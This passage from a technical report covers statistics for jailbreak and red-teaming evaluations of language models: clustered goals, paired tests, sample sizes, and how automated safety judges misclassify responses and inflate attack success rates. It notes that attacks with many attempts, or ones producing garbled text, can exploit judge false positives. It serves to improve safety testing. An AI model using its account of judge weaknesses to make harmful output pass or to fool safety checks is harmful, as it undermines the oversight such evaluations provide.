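If 100 goals fall into ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within families, they are equivalent to about 53 independent goals, and the standard error for a 20% rate rises from 4.0 to 5.5 points. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 18 independent goals, and the standard error is 9.4 points. Repeated attempts cause the same problem, because the attempts on one goal are also a family. In the worked case, their correlation is one third, so 1,000 attempts in families of ten are equivalent to 250 independent attempts, which again gives the correct standard error of 2.5 points.

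Miller measured the effect on three ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for clustering tripled the standard error. On MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages, it made the standard error 1.9 times as large, and on the third benchmark only 1.1 times as large. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for the common jailbreak datasets, so we don't know how large the correction should be for a typical scan.

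A team can still protect itself by recording which goals it derived from which original and resampling whole families when it calculates an interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of a question. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Even a corrected formula may give intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few families. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters had the right coverage at every size.

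### Comparing two rates on the same goals

It can be misleading to compare two rates by checking whether their intervals overlap, as people often do. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, a second attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 9% of the time, with an interval of 4.8% to 16.2%, which overlaps the first attack's interval of 13.3% to 28.9%. The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$, which is 4.9 points here. The 11-point gap is more than twice that, so chance alone would rarely produce it.

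A stronger test is possible when both rates come from the same goals. Suppose the team adds a filter, reruns the same 100 goals, and sees the successes fall from 20 to 12. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.12, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If the filter did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time.

McNemar's test uses only the goals whose result changed. If nine goals stopped working and one started, the team has fairly good evidence that the filter helps, because ten fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly only 2.1% of the time. If 14 goals stopped working and six started, the rates would still be 20% and 12%, but the p-value would rise from 0.021 to about 0.12. For small samples, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of the test, which is slightly less conservative.

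Pairing helps because an easy goal tends to be easy for both versions, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty. The randomness in the responses remains. With the success probabilities in the worked case, two runs of an unchanged model would disagree on about 21 of 100 goals. It therefore helps to combine pairing with repeated attempts, as Wang also found on ordinary benchmarks. The table shows roughly how large a difference between two systems must be to reach the 0.05 cutoff. The middle column applies the two-layer formula to 100 goals, with ten attempts in the "averaged" rows, and assumes that the same goals are easy for both systems. The last column gives Wang's figures for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions.

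| Design | 100 goals, rates near 20% | HumanEval, accuracy near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 11 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged attempts | 7 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt | 9 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged attempts | 3 points | 2 to 4 points |

This design would help less with a defense that blocks some goals completely and leaves others untouched, because the same goals would no longer be easy to achieve against both versions. With several attempts per goal, McNemar's test no longer applies directly, and the team would instead calculate the standard error from the difference in success rate on each goal.

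Safety researchers still often use unpaired tests. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, reports Wilson intervals but compares rates with tests that treat the prompts as independent. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also uses an unpaired test, to compare seven models with 250 results each. When the goals are the same, an unpaired test usually makes real differences harder to detect without making false positives more likely.

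Pairing can't help the team rank the categories, though, because a goal in one category, such as phishing, has no natural match in another, such as self-harm. The team can use pairing later to check whether a fix has lowered the rate within one category.

### How many goals a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For an unpaired comparison of true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 0.05 cutoff, the number of goals needed in each arm is about

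$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 10% rate takes about 200 goals per arm, and distinguishing 20% from 15% takes about 900. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of goals needed. If the true rates for the team's fifth and sixth categories were exactly 34% and 33%, the team would need about 35,000 goals in each category to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

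With 100 goals per category, the test would detect a difference between true rates of 20% and 10% only about half the time. It can reliably distinguish a category with a true rate of 20% only from categories with true rates above about 38% or below about 7%.

A paired test needs fewer goals when few results change. If 15% of goals have different results under two versions of a system, about 115 goals are enough to distinguish a 20% success rate from 10%, and about 470 to distinguish 20% from 15%. More attempts per goal also help. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, several times more than most safety datasets contain.

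### Intervals for many attempts

The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval without a formula. It repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, recalculates the rate each time, and uses the range of those rates as the interval. Based on simulations, Arawjo strongly warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. Bowyer and colleagues also found them too narrow in small tests.

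The bootstrap can also miss successes that matter for ASR@k. Resampling can drop a goal's observed successes, but if all ten attempts failed, every resample contains ten failures and the bootstrap treats the goal as impossible. Yet a goal with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails ten times in a row 60% of the time, and it would succeed at least once in 50 attempts 92% of the time.

In the worked case, about 42% of goals would show no success in ten attempts. If the team estimated ASR@100 by resampling attempts within each goal, the estimate could never exceed the 58% of goals that had shown a success, although the true ASR@100 is about 82%. Resampling whole goals as well, as *PersistBench* (2026) does for a benchmark of chatbot memory, correctly accounts for the random choice of goals, but here it would move the 58% ceiling by only about ten points in either direction. If no goal had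 shown a success, the resampling interval would shrink to a single point. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, cautions that such an interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty.

When the team has made $k$ attempts on each goal, it can count the goals with at least one success and compute a Wilson interval for that proportion, since each goal has only two possible outcomes. To estimate the rate for more attempts per goal than it has made, the team can use the Beta model from Feng and colleagues, who also derive an approximate uncertainty for the fitted parameters.

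### What zero successes prove

A category with no successes goes to the bottom of the list and probably gets no fix, even though its true rate may be above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes on $n$ independent goals is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit of about $3/n$, known as the rule of three. Zero successes in 100 goals are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and zero in ten with a rate of up to 26%.

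Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the model has an elevated harm rate $p_u$ or that it has half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1 - p_u}{1 - p_u/2}\right)^n.$$

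For 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench dataset, and an elevated rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test should now lower the probability of the elevated rate only from 50% to about 44%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

A clean result is much more informative when the elevated rate is higher. If the elevated rate is 1%, 458 prompts without a success cut the odds of that rate tenfold, and AdvBench has more prompts than that. If it is 0.1%, the same update takes 4,602 prompts. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that any one result can shift belief under a given testing budget. For a clean result on a fixed set of prompts, the ceiling is so low for rare harms that a modestly larger benchmark doesn't help much.

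The ratio is 0.77 partly because the two hypothesized rates, 0.1% and 0.05%, are hard to tell apart. Comparing 0.1% with a rate of zero would give a ratio of 0.59. That is still weak evidence, so Kaur's conclusion about rare harms holds.

Kaur also finds that, at a 1% rate, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Both results favor the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average. At 0.1%, one failure instead favors the higher rate and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean run.

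All of these calculations assume approximately independent trials. If the 520 prompts were 52 families of ten that always succeed or fail together, a test with no harmful responses would count as only 52 trials, and the upper limit on the harm rate would rise from 0.57% to 5.6%. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has also run only one trial.

Even a careful disclosure can leave it unclear whether a rate counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. Counting prompts gives an exact confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users would experience.

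For rare harms, Kaur suggests using tests that better distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then reduces the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a 0.1% harm rate. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring them for a real campaign would require models already known to be dangerous or acceptable.

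### When a small test is enough

Beyer and colleagues criticize small safety datasets but also give the best defense of them. Strong attacks can need hundreds of thousands of model calls per prompt, so a larger dataset may require more compute than a university group has. A small dataset can also be enough when the effect is large. They cite work that convincingly showed very high success rates for adaptive attacks with only 50 requests.

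Distinguishing a true success rate of 70% from one of 20% takes only about a dozen goals per attack. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports almost exactly this gap on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where its own attack reached 70% and the strongest earlier attack reached 20%. One hundred trials of each are enough to show which did better. On GPT-5, however, four attacks scored 97%, 96%, 93% and 92%, and 100 trials of each are too few to rank them.

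Even a few hundred prompts can leave a question open. Beyer and colleagues reexamined a claim by OpenAI researchers that the model o1 was better than earlier models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. On the public datasets, o1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 274 to 247 correct refusals out of 313, a difference that chance would rarely produce. On harmless requests it led by about 232 to 222 out of 250, with a p-value of 0.12. Beyer and colleagues had to estimate these counts from a chart, so they could not run a paired test. If o1 alone had been right on 15 requests and Claude alone on five, a paired test would have given a p-value of 0.04. (They accept OpenAI's overall finding because larger internal datasets also support it.)

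The team's 100 goals per category are plenty to show that a category at 80% is worse than one at 5%, but too few to separate categories near the top-five cutoff. The fifth category scored 34%, and when the others are compared with it one at a time, only those at 21% or below are clearly lower. Any category that scored between 22% and 33% could have a true rate high enough to belong in the top five.

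## How the judge changes the rate

The intervals in the previous section show how much a rate can vary by chance when the judge labels every response correctly. Real judges make mistakes, and a larger test does not average them out because the judge keeps making the same ones.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts any response without one as a success. Early jailbreak studies often used this method, as Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. The search takes almost no computation, but a model can decline without using any phrase on the list. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, give the example of a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents to keep detergent away from their children,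 and the phrase search counted the warning as a successful jailbreak.

A trained classifier is a model that developers have fine-tuned on labeled responses. HarmBench includes one built from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The classifier takes a description of the harmful behavior and the response, and outputs yes or no. Such a classifier can fail on text unlike its training data, which is a risk here because attacks and defenses both change how a model writes.

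Many testers instead give a general-purpose language model written instructions for judging responses. In the simplest version, the model gives a single verdict. With the rubric from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, it first decides whether the response is a refusal and then scores how specific and convincing it is. JADES, a newer method, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Language model judges make their own mistakes. In another example from Davis and colleagues, someone asks how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without detection. The target model's response opens with "Certainly" but explains how to investigate a hacked wallet, and the judge marks it as a success.

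People are the slowest and most expensive judges, and researchers use their labels as the standard for the other three. But people don't always agree with each other. On one dataset that Mu used, three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Judges sometimes disagree because they define success differently. If a model writes malware that doesn't run, one judge may count the response as a success while another requires working code. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a judge's accuracy can't be measured until someone has defined what it should detect, and that jailbreak studies seldom do this.

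### How errors turn into a wrong rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, as before. A fraction $\alpha$ of the responses are real successes, and the judge catches a fraction TPR of those. The other $1-\alpha$ are failures, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those too. The expected result is therefore

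$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can get different scores from a judge that is equally accurate on both:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

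For model A, the judge labels more successful attacks as failures than failed attacks as successes, and for model B it does the opposite. With 1,000 goals per model, the 14-point gap would be more than six standard errors, so more data would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

The judge distorts comparisons less when its TPR and FPR are the same for every system. Subtracting the formula for one model from the formula for another shows that the measured gap is $(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$ times the true gap. On average, the order stays the same but the differences shrink. The judge in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, a true difference of ten points shrinks to 4.6, and detecting it takes roughly five times as many goals. A model that never gave a hazardous response would still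 score about 38%. The benchmark's documentation warns readers not to treat its absolute rates as precise. It justifies relative grades by saying that comparing every system with a fixed reference removes part of the shared error. That works for errors that all the systems share, but not for errors more common with some systems than others.

The comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the previous section is a real case of the second kind. Its refusal counts came from an automated judge. When OpenAI had people check the responses, Claude's attack success rate fell from 21% to 10% and o1's from 12.5% to 8%. Beyer and colleagues calculate that the p-value for the difference rises from about 0.004 to 0.38. Most of o1's apparent lead on this dataset came from the judge overcounting successful attacks on Claude by more than it did for o1.

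Judge errors can also distort a choice between defenses. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding by Hughes and colleagues that judges give more false positives on models with circuit breakers, a defense that makes a model produce garbled text when it starts to answer a harmful request. A team relying on the judge could reject this defense because the judge counted gibberish as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a similar problem with Claude 2.1, whose distinctive safe responses were often mistaken for harmful ones by two judges.

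For the team with 25 attack categories, differences in the judge's error rates between categories are enough to change the ranking. Suppose two categories both have a true rate of 20% and the judge catches 90% of real successes in both, but its FPR is 5% in one and 20% in the other. Their expected measured rates are 22% and 34%. The category at 34% ranks fifth, and the one at 22% ranks far too low to be selected.

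### The same scan with different judges

Erez and colleagues tested this on garak by running 25 attack categories against three models (Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini), three times each. They report collecting about 23,000 responses, although their appendix gives a maximum of 1,800 per scan, or 16,200 for nine scans. They scored every response twice, once with garak's default judge for that category and once with Grok-4.1, which followed a general rubric. Most of garak's built-in judges (82%) are rule-based.

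The two sets of judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half the responses in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading.

A high disagreement rate doesn't have to mean a large difference in ASR. Suppose that out of $N$ responses, $a$ are successes only according to the first judge and $b$ only according to the second. Then

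$$|\text{ASR}_1 - \text{ASR}_2| = \frac{|a-b|}{N} \;\le\; \frac{a+b}{N} = D,$$

where $D$ is the disagreement rate. If the judges disagree on 30 of 100 responses and split them 15 to 15, they report exactly the same ASR. Disagreement is therefore a cap on how far the rate can move.

Erez and colleagues' headline result is that scores can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. They calculated these ranges by taking the ASR with Grok as the judge, then adding and subtracting the rate at which Grok disagreed with another language model, GPT-5.2. So 33 points is the most the rate could change if every disagreement went the same way, and the paper doesn't show that any rate was wrong by that much. The number is also puzzling because Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 59.5% of responses in the Topic category, which would give ±40.5 points by the same method.

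GPT-5.2 also supplied the reference labels for measuring accuracy. Garak's default judges matched those labels 72% of the time, and Grok matched them 89% of the time. In MalwareGen, a category of malware requests, the default judge matched 21% and Grok 95%. In Misleading, the default judge matched only 2%. Reversing its labels there would make it almost perfect, so its rule may well define success the opposite way round.

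The first author labeled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2's reference labels on 93%, so the overall gap between 72% and 89% is probably real. The accuracy in any one category is much less certain, because the sample has only about eight responses for each of the 25 categories, and ten of GPT-5.2's 14 errors were in Encoding, ANSI Escape and Topic.

The default judges did better than Grok in four of the 22 flagged categories, so replacing all 22 judges wasn't the best policy. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements. Replacing all 22 added only $5.25 to a scan that cost less than $15, which is very little for a team about to spend weeks of engineering time on its top five categories.

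### Five million responses and two classifiers

Garak's default judges are crude. Beyer and colleagues compared two purpose-built judges, the HarmBench classifier and a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge, on 5,269,564 responses from ten attacks on 25 models, using 300 HarmBench goals.

StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition. The gap varied, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models, so the choice of judge can affect comparisons between them. It varied considerably even among four models built from the same Mistral 7B base.

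The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate. It may also overstate how much the judges disagree on a single response, because it counted a goal as a success if the judge flagged any of the attack's attempts. A small difference in how often two judges flag a response can become a large difference in ASR after a few hundred attempts. Most attacks get many attempts in practice, though, so these larger differences are the ones that matter to readers of jailbreak papers.

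### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the harshest assessment of automated judges, finding them only slightly better than random guessing. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench goals. A StrongREJECT judge scored every response, and people then rated flagged responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 and above counted as harmful.

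The researchers used these ratings to test four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3. They chose 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. On unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was about 45% for responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

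People labeled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so "near chance" describes how judges do on these hard cases, not in general. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses, of which 9,500 are plain refusals that every judge gets right. If a judge is right on 55% of the other 500, its accuracy on the flagged responses is close to chance, but its accuracy on all 10,000 is about 98%. StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless response in the audit, which helps explain why other judges got many of them wrong too. Labeling only flagged responses was sensible, since Best-of-N alone can make up to 10,000 attempts per goal and nearly all of them fail. The flagged responses also matter most for an ASR, because every counted success is one of them.

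The design also hides missed successes. The true rate has two parts:

$$\alpha = (\text{share flagged})\times(\text{precision}) + (\text{share not flagged})\times(\text{miss share}).$$

Precision is the fraction of flagged responses that are real successes, and the miss share is the fraction of unflagged responses that are. The audit measured precision but could not measure the miss share, since nobody read the unflagged responses. Its correction multiplies the ASR by precision, which assumes that no unflagged response was a real success.

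With this correction, Best-of-N fell from the highest success rate to the lowest in the example that the paper highlights. Best-of-N plausibly benefits more than most attacks from false positives, because it gives the judge so many responses to get wrong. But multiplying by precision may correct too much. If 22% of flagged responses are real, a goal with one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success, while a goal with ten has about a 92% chance, if the errors are independent. The researchers similarly recommend collecting several flagged responses for a goal before calling it broken.

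I chose 22% here for a reason that needs explaining.

The paper's label totals are inconsistent. The abstract gives 6,642, which matches the 2,370 labels from the researchers plus 4,272 from hired labelers, but the list of contributions gives 6,442. More seriously, the paper describes 1,437 responses as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%). Since 1,437 is 22% of the total, either the counts or the percentages are swapped. StrongREJECT's precision, the share of the responses it flagged that were harmful, is therefore either 22% or 78%. The lower figure seems more likely, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5.

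Other studies find much better agreement with people. In September 2026, Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses, one of 400 and one of 330. The smaller set contains no refusals. The table gives some of the results.

| Judge | Accuracy, 400 responses | Accuracy, 330 non-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT (rubric) | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| JailbreakBench (single verdict) | not given here | 85.5% |

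The HarmBench classifier, which did no better than guessing in parts of the coin-flip audit, scored 88.3% on the larger set. Easy refusals can't fully explain the difference, because the judges also did well on the set without refusals. A more likely explanation is that no judge had preselected Mu's responses for being confusing. The 330 non-refusals also all came from GPT-4o mini, which probably writes more coherent text than a one-billion-parameter model under attack.

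Accuracy can still overstate how well a judge identifies successful attacks. Only 73 of the 330 non-refusals were real successes, so a judge that always answered "failed" would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's precision and F1 score (a combination of precision and TPR) imply that it caught about 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly flagged about 30 failures. Its ASR would be 26%, close to the true 22%, but only because the missed successes partly offset the false positives. In a category with fewer real successes, there would be fewer misses to offset the false positives, so the judge would overstate the ASR by more.

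Mu's comparison is limited to two English datasets, each built by a team that also designed one of the six judges. It is reassuring that JADES came first on both, including the one its designers didn't build. Together, the two studies suggest that a good judge is reliable on ordinary responses but unreliable on the strange ones that some attacks produce, so a team can't assume that a judge's accuracy on one attack will hold for another.

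### False positives over many attempts

A false positive rate that looks negligible for one attempt becomes a serious problem when an attacker gets many. If a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success on a goal in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-\text{FPR})^k.$$

With an FPR of 1%, the probability that the judge marks at least one of 100 harmless responses as a success is $1-0.99^{100} = 0.63$. The model would therefore have an ASR@100 of 63% even if none of its responses were harmful. To keep false successes below 5% of goals, the FPR would have to be about 0.05%.

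None of the judges in Mu's comparison comes near that. The lowest FPR was 3.9%, for JADES on the non-refusals. But most failed attempts are plain refusals, which a good judge rarely mislabels. If 95% of failures are refusals that the judge always labels correctly, and it flags 3.9% of the rest as successes, its overall FPR is about 0.2%, and 100 attempts per goal produce at least one false success on about 18% of goals. An attack that turns refusals into rambling text can therefore raise its ASR without ever getting a harmful answer.

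When a goal has some real chance of success $p_i$, the judge flags each attempt with probability

$$q_i = \text{TPR}\cdot p_i + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p_i),$$

and the measured ASR@k for that goal is $1-(1-q_i)^k$. Missed successes matter less as $k$ grows, because the attacker only needs the judge to catch one. False positives matter more. Take two attacks that never work, with FPRs of 0.1% and 1% on their responses. One attempt per goal would hardly distinguish them, but after 100 attempts their success rates would be about 10% and 63%.

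Biroli collected 12 million responses from a small Qwen model, 30,000 for each of 400 prompts, and scored them with two judges, Granite and the HarmBench classifier. Granite flagged 4.4% of responses, HarmBench flagged 0.3%, and both flagged only 0.12%. An audit of the 20 hardest prompts found that almost all the successes Granite reported were false, and that these false successes made up about 1.4% of responses. At that rate, 100 attempts would produce at least one false success 76% of the time. The false positive rate also varied between prompts, so no single correction would work for all of them.

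Despite the large difference between the two judges, HarmBench flagged at least one response to 398 of the 400 prompts. With 30,000 attempts per prompt, a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would by itself produce at least one false success on 95% of prompts. The near-100% success rates that some attacks reach with very many attempts are therefore hard to interpret unless a person has checked the responses.

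Checking the flagged responses by hand is feasible because each goal needs only one confirmed success. A person can stop reading at the first real one and ignore the thousands of responses that the judge marked as failures. Beyer and colleagues recommend this manual screening, especially for attacks with many attempts. Asking the same judge for repeated verdicts, as Monteuuis and colleagues do, removes verdicts that flip by chance but leaves any mistake that the judge makes every time.

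### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the team knows its judge's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Statisticians have long used it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The correction gives the correct rate for both models in the table above, since $(0.46-0.16)/0.60$ and $(0.60-0.30)/0.60$ both equal 0.5.

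In practice the team has to estimate TPR and FPR from responses that people have labeled, and this adds uncertainty. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates the variance into three parts. For $n$ goals, $n_1$ labeled successes and $n_0$ labeled failures, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{\text{ASR}(1-\text{ASR})}{n} + \frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}\right].$$

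Testing more goals shrinks only the first part. The other two shrink only when people label more responses.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that the correction increases the standard error in proportion to $1/(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$. For the MLCommons judge, the standard error more than doubles. For a judge with 57% accuracy on a balanced set, TPR minus FPR is only 0.14, so the standard error grows about sevenfold. Even a judge with high accuracy can have a small difference between TPR and FPR. If 90% of attacks fail, a judge that labels every attack "failed" is 90% accurate, but its TPR and FPR are both zero, so the correction is undefined. The corrected rate can also be negative, as when a category has a measured ASR of 10% and the judge's estimated FPR is 16%.

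Labeling some of the scan's own responses is usually a better use of people's time. Arawjo recommends a method called prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, the team draws a random sample of responses, has people label them, and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels to the judge's overall rate. If the judge says 34% and people's labels average 14 points lower than the judge's on the sample, the corrected rate is 20%. The refined version gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. With $N$ responses in total and $N_{\text{lab}}$ labeled by people, the result is about as precise as

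$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

human labels alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human labels.

The next table compares these options for the earlier category with a true rate of 20%, a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 20% and a measured ASR of 34%. Here $\rho^2$ is about 0.35.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| People label all 100 responses | 4.0 points |
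| Judge labels 100, and the team knows its error rates exactly | 6.8 points |
| Judge labels 100, with error rates from 50 successes and 50 failures in another test | 9.4 points |
| Judge labels unlimited responses, with the same error rates | 6.6 points |
| Judge labels 100, and people label 30 of them at random | 6.3 points |
| People label 30 at random, without a judge | 7.3 points |

The uncorrected estimate would be 14 points too high, with a standard error of 4.7 points. Correcting it makes it right on average but less precise, and the judge's labels then add little to what 30 human labels provide on their own.

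When the labels come from another test, the mix of failures and successes affects the standard error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing the mix adaptively to shorten the confidence interval. Most responses in this example are failures, so errors in the estimated FPR matter most. Labeling 80 failures and 20 successes instead of 50 of each would lower the standard error from 9.4 to 8.7 points.

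*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a judge's error rates can in principle be measured once and reused for every model and attack, but only if its TPR and FPR stay the same. The true success rate may change. The comparisons of o1 with Claude and of StrongREJECT with HarmBench give good reason to doubt that the error rates stay the same, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting them separately for each model and each attack.

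Estimating separate error rates for each category takes many labels, though. At 100 labels for each of 25 categories, the team would need 2,500, the number of responses in its whole scan, so it might as well have people judge everything. Arawjo suggests at least 30 random labels per condition, or 750 for the team, and advises making the correction even when a judge agrees well with people. In one set of simulations, using a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, a level of agreement that researchers often call "almost perfect", led to false findings of a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

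Beyer and colleagues ask for less, suggesting that anyone proposing a new attack or defense check about 100 examples by hand. This would reveal a judge that had failed completely, but it protects ASR@100 much less. If a person reads 100 attempts that truly failed and the judge flagged none of them, the false positive rate could still be as high as 3%. Over 100 attempts, that rate would produce at least one false success on 95% of goals.

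### Panels and stricter judges

Another common remedy is to take a majority vote among several judges, which works well if the judges make different mistakes. Erez and colleagues found that a vote among Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 was about 88% accurate, slightly less than Grok-4.1 alone, at 89%.

A panel of judges provides less information than its size suggests when the judges' errors are correlated, just as near-duplicate goals do under the design effect from the previous section. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine judges was 0.391, which makes them worth $9/(1+8\times0.391) = 2.18$ independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent judges, even when they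 were unanimous. Both studies used other tasks, so the numbers may differ for jailbreaks.

The coin-flip audit also suggests that judges tend to make the same mistakes. On some goals, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. On responses that every other judge had mislabeled, the remaining judge's accuracy dropped sharply, in one case from 54% to 17%. If the judges' errors were independent, it should have stayed about the same. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct, though disagreement is still a useful sign that a person should check it.

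The researchers also released ReliableBench, a subset of the 41 goals that the judges handled best, on which their average accuracy is 70%. That figure may be optimistic because the researchers chose the goals by judge accuracy in the same data. An ASR computed on the subset also measures only harms that are easy to recognize. Subtle propaganda, for example, might be left out because it is hard to judge.

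Davis and colleagues tried to build a judge that rarely gives false positives. In their semantic reconstruction game, a language model receives only the response and infers what request it would fulfill. A model then writes five decoy requests that resemble the original but ask for something different. For each decoy, a model chooses whether the reconstruction, the decoy or neither matches the original request. The attack counts as successful only if the reconstruction wins most of the five comparisons. A refusal has no substance to reconstruct, so the attack fails immediately.

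The motivation was how much ordinary verdicts depend on the judge model. With the same simple judging prompt, the success rate of I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, was 6% with a Qwen model as judge and 88% with a Gemma model. With the reconstruction game, the rates ranged from 36% to 48% across three judge models. Davis and colleagues also used each judge inside the attack and reran the attack each time, so some of the 82-point spread may come from different attack prompts and responses. They attribute the spread to changing only the judge.

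The game's average error on refusals was at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. On responses that fulfilled the request, its average error was 0.43 for substantive answers and 0.52 for incomplete ones, so it misses many real successes. Davis and colleagues accept these misses in exchange for a conservative estimate, and they warn against using the method alone to certify that a model is safe. A low true positive rate can also distort rankings unless it is equally low for everything being ranked. A category whose successful responses tend to be short or incomplete would look safer than it is.

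The team can correct the judge's rate by having people check both the responses it flags and a sample of those it doesn't. Suppose the judge flags 34 of the 100 responses in the fifth category. People read all 34 and confirm 22, which removes the false positives. They also read 20 of the 66 unflagged responses, chosen at random, and find one real success, which suggests about three among the 66. The corrected rate is about 25%. The estimate of missed successes is uncertain, since one in 20 is compatible with anywhere from one to about 16 real successes among the 66. Reading the other 46 responses would remove that uncertainty for these 100 goals, and may be worth an afternoon for a category this close to the cutoff.

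## Wording, templates and settings that move the rate

Even if people check every label by hand, a category's rate still depends on choices that the team made before it sent the first prompt. Four things can vary while the test nominally covers the same weakness:

- the phrasing of each goal;
- the wrapper that an attack puts around the goal;
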